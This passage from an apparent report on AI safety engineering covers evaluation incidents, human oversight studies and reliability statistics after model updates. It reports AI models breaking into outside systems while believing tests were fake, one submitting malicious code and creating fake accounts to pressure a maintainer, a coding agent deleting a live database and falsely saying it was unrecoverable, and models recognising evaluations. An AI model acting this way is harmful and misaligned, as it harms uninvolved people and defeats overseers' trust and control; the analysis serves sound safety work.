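| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises the drop from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in the hacking exercise, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a steady improvement. The sandbox results do suggest a general improvement, which matters more to most operators because they use agents for ordinary work.

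The percentages are a poor guide to how often a deployed model would do such things. An AI auditor built each scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour. "Severely harmful" covered actions from faking an identity to breaking into another organisation's system. Nobody knows how often real users give an agent an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that its surroundings were at least partly fake.

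That last problem is hard to solve. If a model acts badly only when it thinks nothing is real, a simulation may exaggerate the danger. But Mythos 5 also wrote that nothing was real while it was attacking real systems, so it is only slightly reassuring that the model was right when it said this in the simulation.

### Operator error and design error

The tests relied on the usual kind of safety claim, that the model never harms outside systems as long as its machine has no internet access. The machines in the incidents did have access, so the incidents did not disprove this claim, but they did disprove the stronger claim that the model behaves acceptably even when the isolation fails. Anthropic holds its models to that stronger standard, writing that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

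Either sealing the machine or making the models more careful would have prevented most of the harm. The models could not have reached anybody from a sealed machine, and a more careful model would have stopped when the evidence became strong, even on an open one. Because the accident needed both faults, there is no good way to divide the blame between them. It is more useful to ask what would happen if somebody repaired only one.

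In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 could therefore behave recklessly even when its internet access was not an accident. However, granting that access was still an operator's decision, which AISI no longer makes as standard, and AISI had also run the model without its usual filters.

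The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the Anthropic incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. This fairly describes their shared cause, but the AISI case makes the model's role hard to ignore. Fixing only the model would not be enough either, given how often the newer models still misbehaved in the simulation. AISI concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

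The model's fault also goes back partly to a human decision. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without a few early training tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, for example by rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably made the model less well behaved. It was also a mistake in Reason's sense, since the staff carried out their plan correctly. The design error was therefore a latent human error, made earlier and elsewhere.

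### Agents that delete live data

Many operators give coding agents access to systems that customers depend on. Rabanser and colleagues list a case from July 2025, when the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. An operator who believed this might not have tried to restore it.

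The agent's command was the active error, and the latent error was a set-up that let the agent delete live data while it was still developing the application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That separation would also protect the data from a tired programmer who typed a command into the wrong window.

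When Opus 4.7 deleted a real account, the company that lost the data had never given the model any access, so it had no permissions to revoke. It could only have secured its own systems, which Irregular describes as lacking several common protections. An operator's error can therefore harm people who have no contract with the operator and don't know a test is under way.

When an agent has legitimate access, it is most useful to ask what its login would let it destroy if something went wrong. Backups help only if the same login cannot delete them too. A delay before permanent deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, though a supervisor may still miss it.

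### The chance of at least one bad set-up

Even careful people make errors if they repeat a task often enough. Suppose an engineer has a 0.003 chance, or 3 in 1,000, of leaving a dangerous error in any one set-up. The figure is only for illustration. Over 200 set-ups, the chance of at least one such error is

> 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

A second person who checks each set-up can catch many errors, but only those that the first person makes alone. Suppose the checker normally catches 90% of errors, but half the errors come from a mistaken belief that both people share, such as "this machine has no internet access". The checker will catch none of that half, so the overall catch rate falls to 45%.

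| Checking | Chance that an error remains in one set-up | Chance of at least one in 200 set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003 | 45% |
| One independent checker, who catches 90% | 0.0003 | 6% |
| One checker, who shares half the errors | 0.00165 | 28% |
| Two checkers, who both share that half | 0.001515 | 26% |

A second checker hardly helps if they share the first checker's false belief, so an organisation that responds to an accident by requiring another signature may gain very little safety.

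The calculation also assumes that errors in different set-ups are unrelated. If engineers copy all 200 set-ups from one template, the chance of any error falls to 0.3%, but an error in the template affects all 200. In Anthropic's case, the early Opus 4.6 found a route to the internet in January, and the research model later used the same route in a different exercise.

Some errors appear without anybody changing the set-up. An engineer can choose a fictional company name that nobody is using, and a real business can register it a month later. Irregular therefore wants to recheck its tests before each run.

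An automatic check that tries to reach an outside address, and cancels the test if it succeeds, doesn't depend on what either company believes about the connection. Anthropic now expects testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. The check has to try the right routes, though. In the research model's exercise, the route to the internet ran through the practice machines that the model was supposed to attack, so a check from the model's own machine alone could have missed the connection.

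## Can human supervisors catch what the design misses?

Human supervisors catch many errors when they can judge each case for themselves, but very few when they must approve a long series of requests that are nearly always fine. Many designs still rely on a person watching the system as the last safeguard, as Uber's did at Tempe. In one large test, people stopped only about one in seven of the dangerous commands that a coding agent seemed to be requesting. In Swedish breast screening, however, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it.

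### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers often automate a job because they think people do it unreliably. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people are then left with the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate. In the industrial plants she wrote about, operators had to watch the automatic controls and take over when the controls failed.

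Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use. An operator who once ran the plant by hand but has spent years watching a computer do it may now be inexperienced. Yet operators have to step in only when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on skills operators had learned by running them manually, which later generations would never acquire.

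Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of attention that even a highly motivated person can keep watch for only about half an hour when very little is happening. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people, nobody can check those decisions as they happen.

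Some of this matters less for AI. A supervisor who approves refunds doesn't need a pilot's timing but does need to know what a fraudulent claim looks like, and that knowledge also fades if the assistant handles nearly all the claims. Bainbridge reasoned from earlier research and did not measure how much supervisors miss. More recent experiments have tried to measure it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It produces errors of omission, when people overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice. Most of the recent experiments measure errors of commission, which are easier to test for.

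*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases in which they appeared, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without any.

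Wrong advice had a smaller effect on pathologists' judgements. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments in which medical experts estimated a percentage from tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 cases, they then moved their own estimate across a 25% threshold. The AI's estimate led them to correct a mistake in 29 of these cases and to abandon a right answer in the other 38. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

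Training may help supervisors reject an AI's wrong advice, though the evidence is indirect. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change the answer. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These shares appear to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the study's statistical model gives about 8% and 18%. The cadets did better in the practice rounds and took the test three years after the public did, so their training may not explain the whole difference.

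The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when corrections took extra work. Those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer errors.

A more accurate AI can make its supervisor less reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the AI is usually still worthwhile. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its supervisor catches half, so 50 get through. A better assistant makes 10 errors in the same number of cases, and its more trusting supervisor catches one. Only nine get through, but nearly all the safety now comes from the assistant, and a safety argument that still assumes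 the supervisor catches half the errors would be badly wrong.

People can also trust a system too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Telling supervisors to be more suspicious would therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

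### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) tested how doctors performed without the software once they were used to it.

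Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. The margin of error for this drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

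The study was observational. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to AI at random, and AI was not the only thing that changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, nearly doubled to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment could not account for every other difference between the periods.

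One result fits these alternatives fairly well. On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI at all. That difference could be chance, but if examinations both with and without AI got worse, a change in patients or workload is an obvious possible cause. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to relying on AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They add that this might explain part of AI's advantage in earlier randomized trials, if the examinations without AI in those trials had got worse.

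"Deskilling" may be the wrong word. To rule out an unrelated trend, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much over a short period. That argument also counts against a real loss of skill within three months. A habit of looking less carefully could develop faster and might also be easier to reverse.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

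| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian study's margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of about five points among experienced doctors. Its measure also left out the smallest growths, which a less attentive doctor might be most likely to miss. It is reasonable to worry that doctors lose skill through using AI, but the evidence that they do is weak.

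### Approval of coding agents' requests

A coding agent often asks its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and attributed this to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off entirely.

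Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether they are, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time: about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic check, which blocked 89%.

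| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most for a design in which a person reviews the commands that an automatic check allows. The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of them, or 5%. Adding the person would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

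Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to show that users no longer needed to approve each command. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. Developers protecting their own work would probably do better, though it is hard to say by how much. The practice environment is a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because it stayed the same throughout.

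The same users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety. But they show that people do read what an agent proposes when they are asked less often and have an opinion about the answer.

### Alarm load

A system can alert its supervisor only to suspicious actions instead of asking about every one. The supervisor then has fewer cases to review, but most of the alarms may still be false. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes how the South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events to look for people with outstanding arrest warrants. The system produced 234 correct matches and 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of its alarms were false.

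That doesn't mean the system misidentified 91.3% of the people it scanned. False alarms can outnumber correct ones even if the software is quite accurate, because wanted people are rare. Suppose 100,000 people attend an event and 50 of them are wanted. The software recognises 90% of the wanted people, which makes 45 correct alarms, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, which makes about 500 false ones. The share of false alarms is

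> 500 ÷ (500 + 45) ≈ 0.92

If 5,000 of the 100,000 were wanted, the same software would produce 4,500 correct alarms and 475 false ones, so fewer than 10% of its alarms would be false. But dangerous actions by a well-behaved agent are rare, so its supervisor should expect mostly false alarms. The police could reduce false alarms by demanding a closer match, but they would then miss more wanted people.

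Whether people can cope with the alarms depends on the situation in which they receive them. The Welsh system raised an average of 179 alarms per event. Dietterich did not know the force's procedures, but he could imagine an organisation handling that many well by having people check every alarm and look for patterns in the errors. He contrasted this with a proposal to put face recognition into American police officers' body cameras. An officer confronting somebody who may be armed cannot stop to consider that nine out of ten alarms are false.

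### The mammography trial

The best evidence for people working with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two forms of breast screening. In the standard form, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the scans with low or intermediate scores, about 90% of the total, and two read the rest.

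*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so the extra detections did not come from raising more false alarms. Slightly fewer women screened with AI were diagnosed with cancer between screenings (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), though that difference could be due to chance. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

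Results from routine screening elsewhere are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, detection rose and false positives fell after the national programme introduced AI.

The trial is strong evidence that the combination works, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. That would have required a third group in which the AI decided alone. The trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or, as Sánchez notes, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Sánchez also reviews smaller experiments in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Those results are compatible with the trial's, because if the AI is right often enough, radiologists who rely on it can gain more from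 its correct suggestions than they lose from its errors.

### Supervision that works and supervision in name only

A radiologist can look at the scan and see whether a spot an AI has marked is suspicious, but a supervisor who sees only an AI's summary can judge little more than whether it sounds plausible. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research suggesting that having the AI explain its answer, a common remedy, reduces excessive trust only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase that trust.

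It also helps if people decide before they see the AI's advice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each scan without knowing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than ordinary double reading. However, it saves no work at the first stage, and bad advice can still mislead people who decide first. Everyone in Kahn and colleagues' experiment answered first, and some still abandoned a right answer.

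Supervisors need few enough cases to think about each one, and some indication of which ones deserve the most attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports an experiment in which 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw a general figure for ChatGPT's accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The lights would be much less useful if all the models made the same mistake, because a green light on a wrong answer gives people another reason to believe it.

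Some failures happen too fast for any supervisor to catch. Bainbridge advised that a process which can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For slower failures, she recommended letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Companies may be reluctant to pay for this when the automation hardly ever fails, even though supervisors then get the least practice from their ordinary work.

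The supervisor in the refund example has none of these advantages. Handling 300 requests in an eight-hour day leaves 96 seconds for each, without breaks. The shop could raise the limit for routine returns, so that perhaps 30 requests a day still need a person, and accept the risk of a few more bad refunds among the rest. It could also show the supervisor the order record and the customer's message first, and the assistant's recommendation only after the supervisor has made a provisional decision.

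The shop should also measure how well this works by occasionally adding false claims and counting how many the supervisor refuses. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. A few test claims should do less damage, since the shop identifies them as tests afterwards. If the supervisor approves 17 out of 20, the shop should stop counting the approval as a safeguard and limit the assistant's payments in some other way.

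## How much evidence of safety is left after a change?

Strictly speaking, an update leaves no evidence of safety, because the developer tested a different system. Most updates change very little, however, so discarding the old results would be wasteful. How much a developer can keep depends on how sure they are that the update made nothing worse, and even a 1% chance that it did can matter more than the old version's entire record.

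### Tests without a failure

Suppose the refund assistant has the same small chance, p, of making a harmful mistake on every task, and its tasks don't affect one another. Its chance of getting through n tasks without a mistake is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record suggests that p is small, but a poor system can also get lucky. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

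> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This value of p is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 clean tasks the bound is 3 in 1,000, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks. If one mistake occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

There is about one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the same rule, the makers of a driverless car would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) quote this figure in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

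A related formula gives the chance that a test finds a fault. If a fault causes a mistake in 1 task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 cases finds it with probability

> 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

The test therefore misses the fault more than nine times out of ten. If the service handles 1,000 tasks a day, the fault has an even chance of affecting a customer within the first week.

| Failure rate | Clean tasks needed to show that the rate is no higher | Time needed at 1,000 tasks a day | Chance that 1,000 tests find a fault of this rate |
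|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8 years | 0.1% |

### A new version every week

Suppose the shop's staff check the result of every task, 1,000 a day, and the AI company replaces the model once a week. If each update resets the count to zero, the shop can collect a clean record of at most 7,000 tasks on one version. The bound is 3/7,000, or about 1 in 2,300, and it never gets lower, even if the service runs for years without a mistake. To show a rate of 1 in 10,000, the shop would have to keep one version for 30 days.

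This seems too strict. After two clean years the assistant has handled 730,000 tasks, and most people would trust next week's version more than a completely new product. One way to account for this is to treat each repair as progress and extend the trend. Engineers have long used reliability growth models to do this, predicting a program's failure rate from how quickly earlier repairs reduced it.

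Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing and repair aircraft software would need. In the experiment they used, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Testing the finished program directly is also impractical. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average.

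The trend also assumes that repairs work. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards. They also cite evidence that some large programs reach a point where the next repair is as likely to make things worse as better.

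An update can still be a good idea even though the developer has less evidence about the new version than about the old one, because a system that is never updated keeps all its known faults. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a statistical model by the software engineer Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults in service makes a fleet of aircraft much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

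### Carrying over the old record

Let θ be the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. If it is no worse, its failure rate is at most the old rate, p_old. If it is worse, suppose the rate is still at most p_worst. The chance that the new version fails on a task is then

> at most θ·p_old + (1 − θ)·p_worst

With θ = 0.99, p_old = 0.0001 and p_worst = 0.05, this is 0.000099 + 0.0005, or about 0.0006. The new version may be six times as likely to fail as the old one, and five-sixths of the total comes from the 1% doubt about the update. Reducing p_old to a tenth of its value would lower the total only to 0.00051, while halving the doubt would lower it to 0.00035.

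The same arithmetic applies to new systems. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger who doesn't know which kind of new model they are on faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The numbers are invented, but approved designs are sometimes dangerous, as the Boeing 737 MAX was.

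Strigini therefore recommends "backup claims", which limit the risk if the main claim is wrong. In the formula, p_worst comes from such a claim, which a shop might base on a separate safeguard that the update doesn't affect. Without a backup claim, p_worst is 1, because the new version might fail every time, and the total rises from 0.0006 to about 0.01.

Tests of the new version can reduce the remaining doubt surprisingly fast. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates the effect with conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate and adjusts these probabilities as evidence comes in. Few people could justify so many numbers, so the conservative version requires only one or two, such as θ, and assumes the worst about the rest. In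 the example, with p_old = 0.0001 and no backup claim, the method gives these worst-case chances of failure per task.

| Clean tests of the new version | If θ = 0.99 | If θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 260 |
| 100 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 7,200 |

Ten clean tests help so much because a version that failed most of the time would almost certainly have failed at least one. After 1,000 clean tests, the main worry is a version that fails about once in 1,000 tasks. The figure never gets better than the old 1 in 10,000, however many tests the new version passes, because the argument is only that the new version is no worse.

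These results depend heavily on θ, and a developer can't just assume that it is 0.99. One way to estimate it is from the record of earlier updates. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a process has succeeded in all n attempts and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a company needs 98 harmless updates in a row to reach 0.99, which takes nearly two years at one a week. The company also has to know that those updates were harmless, but a version that makes a mistake in 1 task out of 10,000 has about an even chance of getting through its week of 7,000 tasks without a mistake.

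Earlier updates are also a poor guide to the next one if it is of a different kind. Nearly every model in the SafeTune experiment became less safe, so a developer using a similar recipe should start with a θ closer to 0 than to 0.99.

The old version's failure rate is uncertain too, and in the worst case the doubts about the two versions add up. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor has a 1% doubt that the old version's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and a 10% doubt that the new version is no worse. The new version's worst-case chance of failure is then about 11% before any testing.

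They also warn that starting with the old version's probabilities and adjusting them for the new tests can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse than the old one. This is because the update may have made a bad system better at passing the tests. Suppose the old version was equally likely to fail once in 10,000 tasks or once in 10, and the new one passes 100 tests. With the old probabilities, the bad case is practically ruled out, and the estimated chance of failure is about 1 in 10,000. But the update may have improved the bad case from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. Such a version would pass all 100 tests 37% of the time, so it remains a serious possibility, and the correct estimate is about 1 in 360.

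Changes in a system's surroundings raise the same problem. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) object to either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it. In their example, a driverless car has driven through a winter without failure and is about to drive in summer. If there is 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones, and each further winter scenario adds less. They leave software updates to future work, so the ratio of about eight to one is not a rule for new versions of a model.

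All these methods need numbers that AI developers rarely publish. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that safety cases generally make yes-or-no claims, for example that a system poses no unacceptable risk. A customer can't work out θ or p_old from such a claim.

### Claims about the near future

A developer who can't show that a system is safe for its whole life might still show that it will probably be safe next month. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same time again, if nothing else is known about it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) show how much prior confidence raises that chance. The table gives how confident an assessor must have been at the start that the system contained no dangerous fault, if they now want to be 95% sure of no accident in the next period.

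| Length of the next period | Confidence needed at the start |
|---|---|
| Five times the past safe operation | 92% |
| Equal to it | 82% |
| One-fifth of it | 50% |
| One twenty-fifth of it | 7% |

A company can use figures like these to decide how far to go at each step of a staged roll-out. It should measure the periods in tasks rather than months, because a growing service completes the same number of tasks in less time. One safe year might support a claim about the next five years if the number of cars stays constant, but about less than the next year and a half if a factory keeps adding cars at a steady rate.

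Few people would give a language model even a 7% chance of having no dangerous fault, because researchers have collected so many jailbreaks. Bishop and colleagues accept that such confidence is generally implausible for complex systems that rely on machine learning. For these systems, they suggest starting from confidence that the failure rate is very low, but this needs additional evidence and gives weaker results. Their method also holds only between upgrades, unless the developer can convincingly show that an upgrade doesn't reduce safety. A service that is updated weekly may therefore have no more than a few days of past operation to use as evidence.

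### Assumptions that AI breaks

The 3/n rule counts independent tests, but AI test cases are often variants of the same task. *AgentS4D* (2026), an agent benchmark with 76 source tasks, accounts for this by grouping cases from the same source task when calculating margins of error. Suppose a developer turns 76 tasks into 1,000 cases by changing names and amounts, and a model always treats the variants of a task alike. The developer then has only 76 independent tests, so the bound is 3/76, or about 4%, rather than 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

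*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor can include doubts about whether the tests are independent in a conservative calculation. The bound then remains valid, although the same tests may support a weaker claim.

Tests also have to resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the tester must draw cases at random from what the system will face, reproduce its surroundings and judge every result correctly. If a judge notices only half of the harmful answers, n tests with none detected support an upper bound of 6/n on the rate of harmful answers.

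Drawing test cases at random from future use is harder when some users are attackers. Suppose a trick makes the refund assistant pay out, but only one request in a million contains it. A random test of practical size would probably miss it. If somebody then posts the trick online and 1% of requests start to use it, the failure rate rises ten-thousandfold, although nobody has changed the system. For deliberate attacks, the effort needed to find a working trick is a more useful measure than the failure rate on random requests.

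The most awkward assumption is that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than earlier models. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then 30,000 clean tests count as only 3,000, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, extra tests add no information about how it behaves in use. An update may also change the share it recognises, so a new version could score better only because it spots more tests. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is, if it is more careless when it thinks nothing is real.

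Checking a sample of real tasks avoids much of this problem, because those tasks are not tests. But the evidence comes only after customers have been exposed to the new version, which is a good reason to start with only a few of them.

### Targeted retesting and evidence about mechanism

Developers can get more out of a limited number of tests by concentrating on what an update could have affected. Suppose the shop changes the code of its gift-voucher tool, and only 2% of tasks use vouchers. If 1,000 voucher tasks run without a mistake, the failure rate for such tasks is at most 3 in 1,000, and they contribute at most

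> 0.02 × 0.003 = 0.00006

to the overall rate, or about 1 in 17,000. It would take 50,000 randomly chosen tasks to include as many voucher tasks.

This works only if the other 98% of tasks are unaffected. A programmer can often check that when the change is to a separate piece of code, but hardly anybody can when it is to a model's weights, since training on code or school maths can change how a model responds to harmful requests. Targeted tests are still worth running after such a change because they are good at finding expected faults, but they don't justify assuming that everything else stayed the same.

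Staff can also replay recorded tasks through both versions and check only those where the two act differently. If the versions differ on 300 of 30,000 tasks, staff read 300 results. The method is less reliable for long conversations, because the recorded customer was replying to the old version and might have answered the new one differently. It also can't find a fault that both versions share.

In many branches of engineering, one test under extreme conditions can replace many ordinary ones. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will probably hold the normal load too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally lacks this kind of continuity, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than at high levels of some measurable stress. A model that withstands a sophisticated attack may still fail against a simple one.

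Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing aircraft software to the required level would take about 115,000 years, so aircraft makers don't rely on testing alone. Regulators accept the software partly because engineers understand how it works and can explain why it should contain few or no faults. If this gives regulators 95% confidence that there are no faults, a period of operation without failure makes it likely that the software will run for another ten times as long without failing.

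Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is infeasible for today's AI, because its behaviour comes from training and its inner workings are opaque. Measuring a model's internal signals can help, but fine-tuning can make a model much less safe while barely changing those signals. Similar signals are therefore weak evidence of similar behaviour, unless researchers know which small differences matter.

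Partial evidence about mechanism could still be valuable. In the table for the refund assistant, 100 clean tests with θ = 0.99 give about the same result as 1,000 clean tests with θ = 0.9. Evidence that justified raising a developer's confidence in an update from 90% to 99% would therefore save about 900 tests.

Such confidence is much easier to justify for ordinary code. A new model doesn't alter the shop's limit check, so a proof about the check remains valid. The shop only has to confirm that nobody has changed the check and that every payment still goes through it.

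## Can a system be designed to stay safe through change and error?

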